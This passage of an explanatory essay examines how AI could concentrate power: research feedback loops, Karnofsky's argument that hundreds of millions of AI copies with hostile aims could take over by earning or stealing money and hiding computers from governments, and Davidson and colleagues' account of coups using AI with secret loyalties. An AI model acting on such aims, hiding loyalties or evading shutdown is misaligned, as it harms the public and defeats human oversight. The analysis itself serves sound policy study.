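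Other inputs could change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues take the tripling of algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study, but also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year. If efficiency grew that fast while research effort only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, and 9% would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster too, since OpenAI reported that coding agents' share of its research computing had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the inputs are very uncertain, and expect the loop to have strengthened as models improved.

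The loop could also speed up progress in only some abilities, such as mathematics and coding, while medicine or management improves slowly. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, no number of AI copies can make it more than twice as fast.

Even a feedback loop that dies away can widen the capability gap between competitors. Suppose one company is always three months ahead of another, and research then speeds up fivefold for both. The leader is still three months ahead, but that lead now represents fifteen months of progress at the old rate. A company that previously had only a slightly better chatbot could then have a large advantage in cyberattacks or weapons design.

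This gives each company a reason not to slow down alone. Kahn (2026), *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes AI companies will slow down voluntarily and calls for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic has asked for a way to slow or pause the leading companies, with each able to verify that the others are complying. Without verification, a company that pauses has to trust competitors that would gain from cheating.

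### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could take over without being far cleverer than any human. He thought that whoever trained the first AI as capable as a person could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. If the copies all had aims that conflicted with ours, humanity would face something like a hostile country with a very large population of skilled workers.

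If training takes, for example, 10^30 operations and running a copy takes 10^14 a second, the amount of computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. The copies would not need bodies at first, because they could earn or steal money, pay people to act for them, and buy computers in places where no government could easily switch them off. They could also do research on weapons or robots. Karnofsky argues that a few hundred million well-organised people could defeat the rest of us, so AI that can do what people do could too.

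His argument requires the copies to have the same aim and to act together without anyone noticing in time. Copies with the same weights would probably share a dangerous aim, but the attack on Hugging Face and the experiment by Yadav and colleagues provide little evidence about how well hundreds of millions of them would cooperate.

The number of copies is easier to dispute. In a 2025 essay on governing AI, Toby Ord pointed out that companies increasingly improve their models by using much more computing power on each task. If the first human-level AI needs 1,000 times as much as Karnofsky assumed, the same chips can run only 300,000 copies instead of 300 million. Many large companies employ more people than that, and governments would have a much better chance of controlling 300,000 copies.

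The objection is a good one for the first year or so. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of work of a given quality falls five- to tenfold a year. If the computing power needed fell as quickly, a 1,000-fold disadvantage would disappear in three to four years. And 300,000 copies would still far outnumber the researchers at the leading AI companies, so their work might shorten that period. High running costs would therefore give people more time to notice a problem and act on it.

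### Rulers who need fewer people

Copies that obey perfectly could be dangerous too, depending on whom they obey. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone trying to seize or keep power has needed many other people to cooperate, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep working. If AI can do these people's jobs, a small group may no longer need them.

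In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared a new government under Wolfgang Kapp. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers began a general strike, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. With enough capable AI agents, Kapp could have replaced the civil servants. The soldiers in Moscow would have been harder to replace, because replacing them would have required robots or drones as well as software.

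A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.7% with 500 people and 95% with five.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could concentrate power. The leader of a country or an AI company could replace staff with AI loyal to that leader. Someone could train a model that seems to obey the law but secretly serves one person. Or a small group could have sole use of the most capable models for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. Every copy of a model with a secret loyalty would share it, and if the copies help train later models, they might pass it on.

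Watching the public has also always taken a lot of labour. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million, and even they couldn't listen to everyone. If each person speaks 16,000 words a day, a model would have to read about 340 billion tokens a day to follow everything 16 million people said. That is less than 2% of the tokens that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI could process daily in 2025. A government would still need microphones, and police to make arrests. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* lists authoritarian surveillance among the risks Anthropic sees even if people keep control of AI.

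Rulers also depend on the public for money. If workers' share of income shrank as it does in Restrepo's model, a government could raise nearly all its taxes from the owners of chips. A strike would then cost it little revenue.

AI could also make a coup harder. Developers can train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, and every copy would then refuse, whereas a general usually needs only some of his soldiers to obey. Davidson and colleagues recommend this training, along with inspections for secret loyalties. But whoever controls the weights can train the refusal out of all the copies at once, while Kapp would have had to win over his civil servants one at a time. The protection therefore depends on requiring several people to approve any change to the model and on letting outsiders check.

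### Who else can run copies

A group can use AI to take over more easily if nobody else has comparable systems, but at present many others have them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares models using ratings based on which of two answers people prefer. In March 2026, the best models of four American companies were within 22 points of each other. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the first model's answer to the fourth's about 53% of the time. DeepSeek's best model was 79 points behind the leader, which would win about 61% of the time. Preferences between short answers may hide larger differences on difficult work.

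Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it later. The best closed model was 3.3% ahead of the best open one in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. In late 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of open models behind closed ones at about three months. That is a short time to have sole use of an ability, unless research speeds up enough that a great deal can happen in three months. Open weights also let criminals train away a model's refusals.

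Anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. At Epoch AI's median estimate of about 15 workers per H100, a university with 1,000 H100s could match 15,000 people on the tasks a model like GPT-5 can do, while OpenAI's inference chips could match about 13 million. Open models therefore spread power widely if it depends on having one very good adviser, but much less if it depends on how many AI workers someone can run.

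Most people pay an AI company for access to its models instead of buying chips. By September 2025, people in more than 150 countries were using Claude, but use per person was much higher in richer countries. Singapore used it 23 times as much as Nigeria relative to its working-age population, according to Anthropic. An AI company can also refuse a customer, raise its prices, or keep its best model for itself. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model even inside the company, after early evidence that it might have critical abilities in cyberattacks.

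Even so, paid access lets small groups do things that used to take a large organisation. Anthropic describes a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A newspaper with five reporters could have agents check every contract its government publishes for signs of corruption. The government can use agents too, and can afford more of them, so the newspaper gains only on tasks where a modest amount of work is enough, such as finding one crooked contract. Defending a whole country's computers against attack takes much more work than that.

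No company owns most of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had between 11% and 15% of those in working order at the end of 2025. Google, which designs its own chips, had nearly as many for its AI lab alone. Owners can rent chips to each other, as SpaceXAI did to Anthropic, so one company could still gather a much larger share if it could afford to. Competition authorities can block the purchase of a rival more easily than they can object to a large rental contract.

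Regulation could limit what the leaders do with their copies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI companies to be more open about risks. In June 2026, he said openness was no longer enough and called for binding rules like those for cars, aeroplanes and medicines. In September, President Trump rejected the idea of new rules, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own staff, but the arrangement is voluntary and the company can end it at any time.

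Rules that cover one model may do little to slow a company down. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, it used 59% fewer chips for training and experiments with that class of model. It used 17% more for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Strict rules could also be too hard for all but the largest companies to follow, or give a government the kind of sole access that Davidson and colleagues worry about.

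### Export controls as limits on labour

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. If chips can do skilled work, these restrictions also limit China's supply of labour. At 15 workers per H100, blocking the sale of 100,000 H100s to a country would deny it the equivalent of 1.5 million workers, though only for tasks the models can do. This figure has the same enormous uncertainty as Epoch AI's estimate.

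A rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025 looked even more like a quota on workers. It would have limited most countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each over the following few years, which is 750,000 workers by the same calculation. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

Export controls on chips limit the number of copies a country can run more than the quality of its best model. A developer trains a model once, and can make up for fewer chips by taking longer or finding better algorithms. DeepSeek and Alibaba were close to the American leaders in Stanford's ratings after more than three years of controls. But each additional copy of a model needs additional chip capacity to run.

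Suppose two countries start with equal computing power and use the same algorithms, which improve enough each year to cut the computing power needed for a given piece of work threefold. After three years, a country that can't add any chips can run 27 times as many copies of an AI agent as it could at the start. A country whose computing power also grows 3.4-fold a year can run more than 1,000 times as many, which is about 39 times as many as the first country. That gap would matter a great deal in a research race or a war, but it may not matter for translating documents, where 27 times as many copies could be plenty.

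No country is completely cut off in this way. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, smugglers bring some in, and Huawei makes its own. Limits on the machines that make advanced chips have slowed Chinese production, and over several years may matter more than limits on the chips themselves. The controls also give China a strong reason to build a complete chip industry, so what is nearly an absolute limit this year could do no more than raise China's costs in ten or fifteen years.

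If countries on neither side of the race get most of their skilled work from AI copies in American data centres, the American government can cut it off by telling a few companies to stop selling. It has never been able to cut off the work of another country's engineers and doctors in this way, because they live and work in that country.
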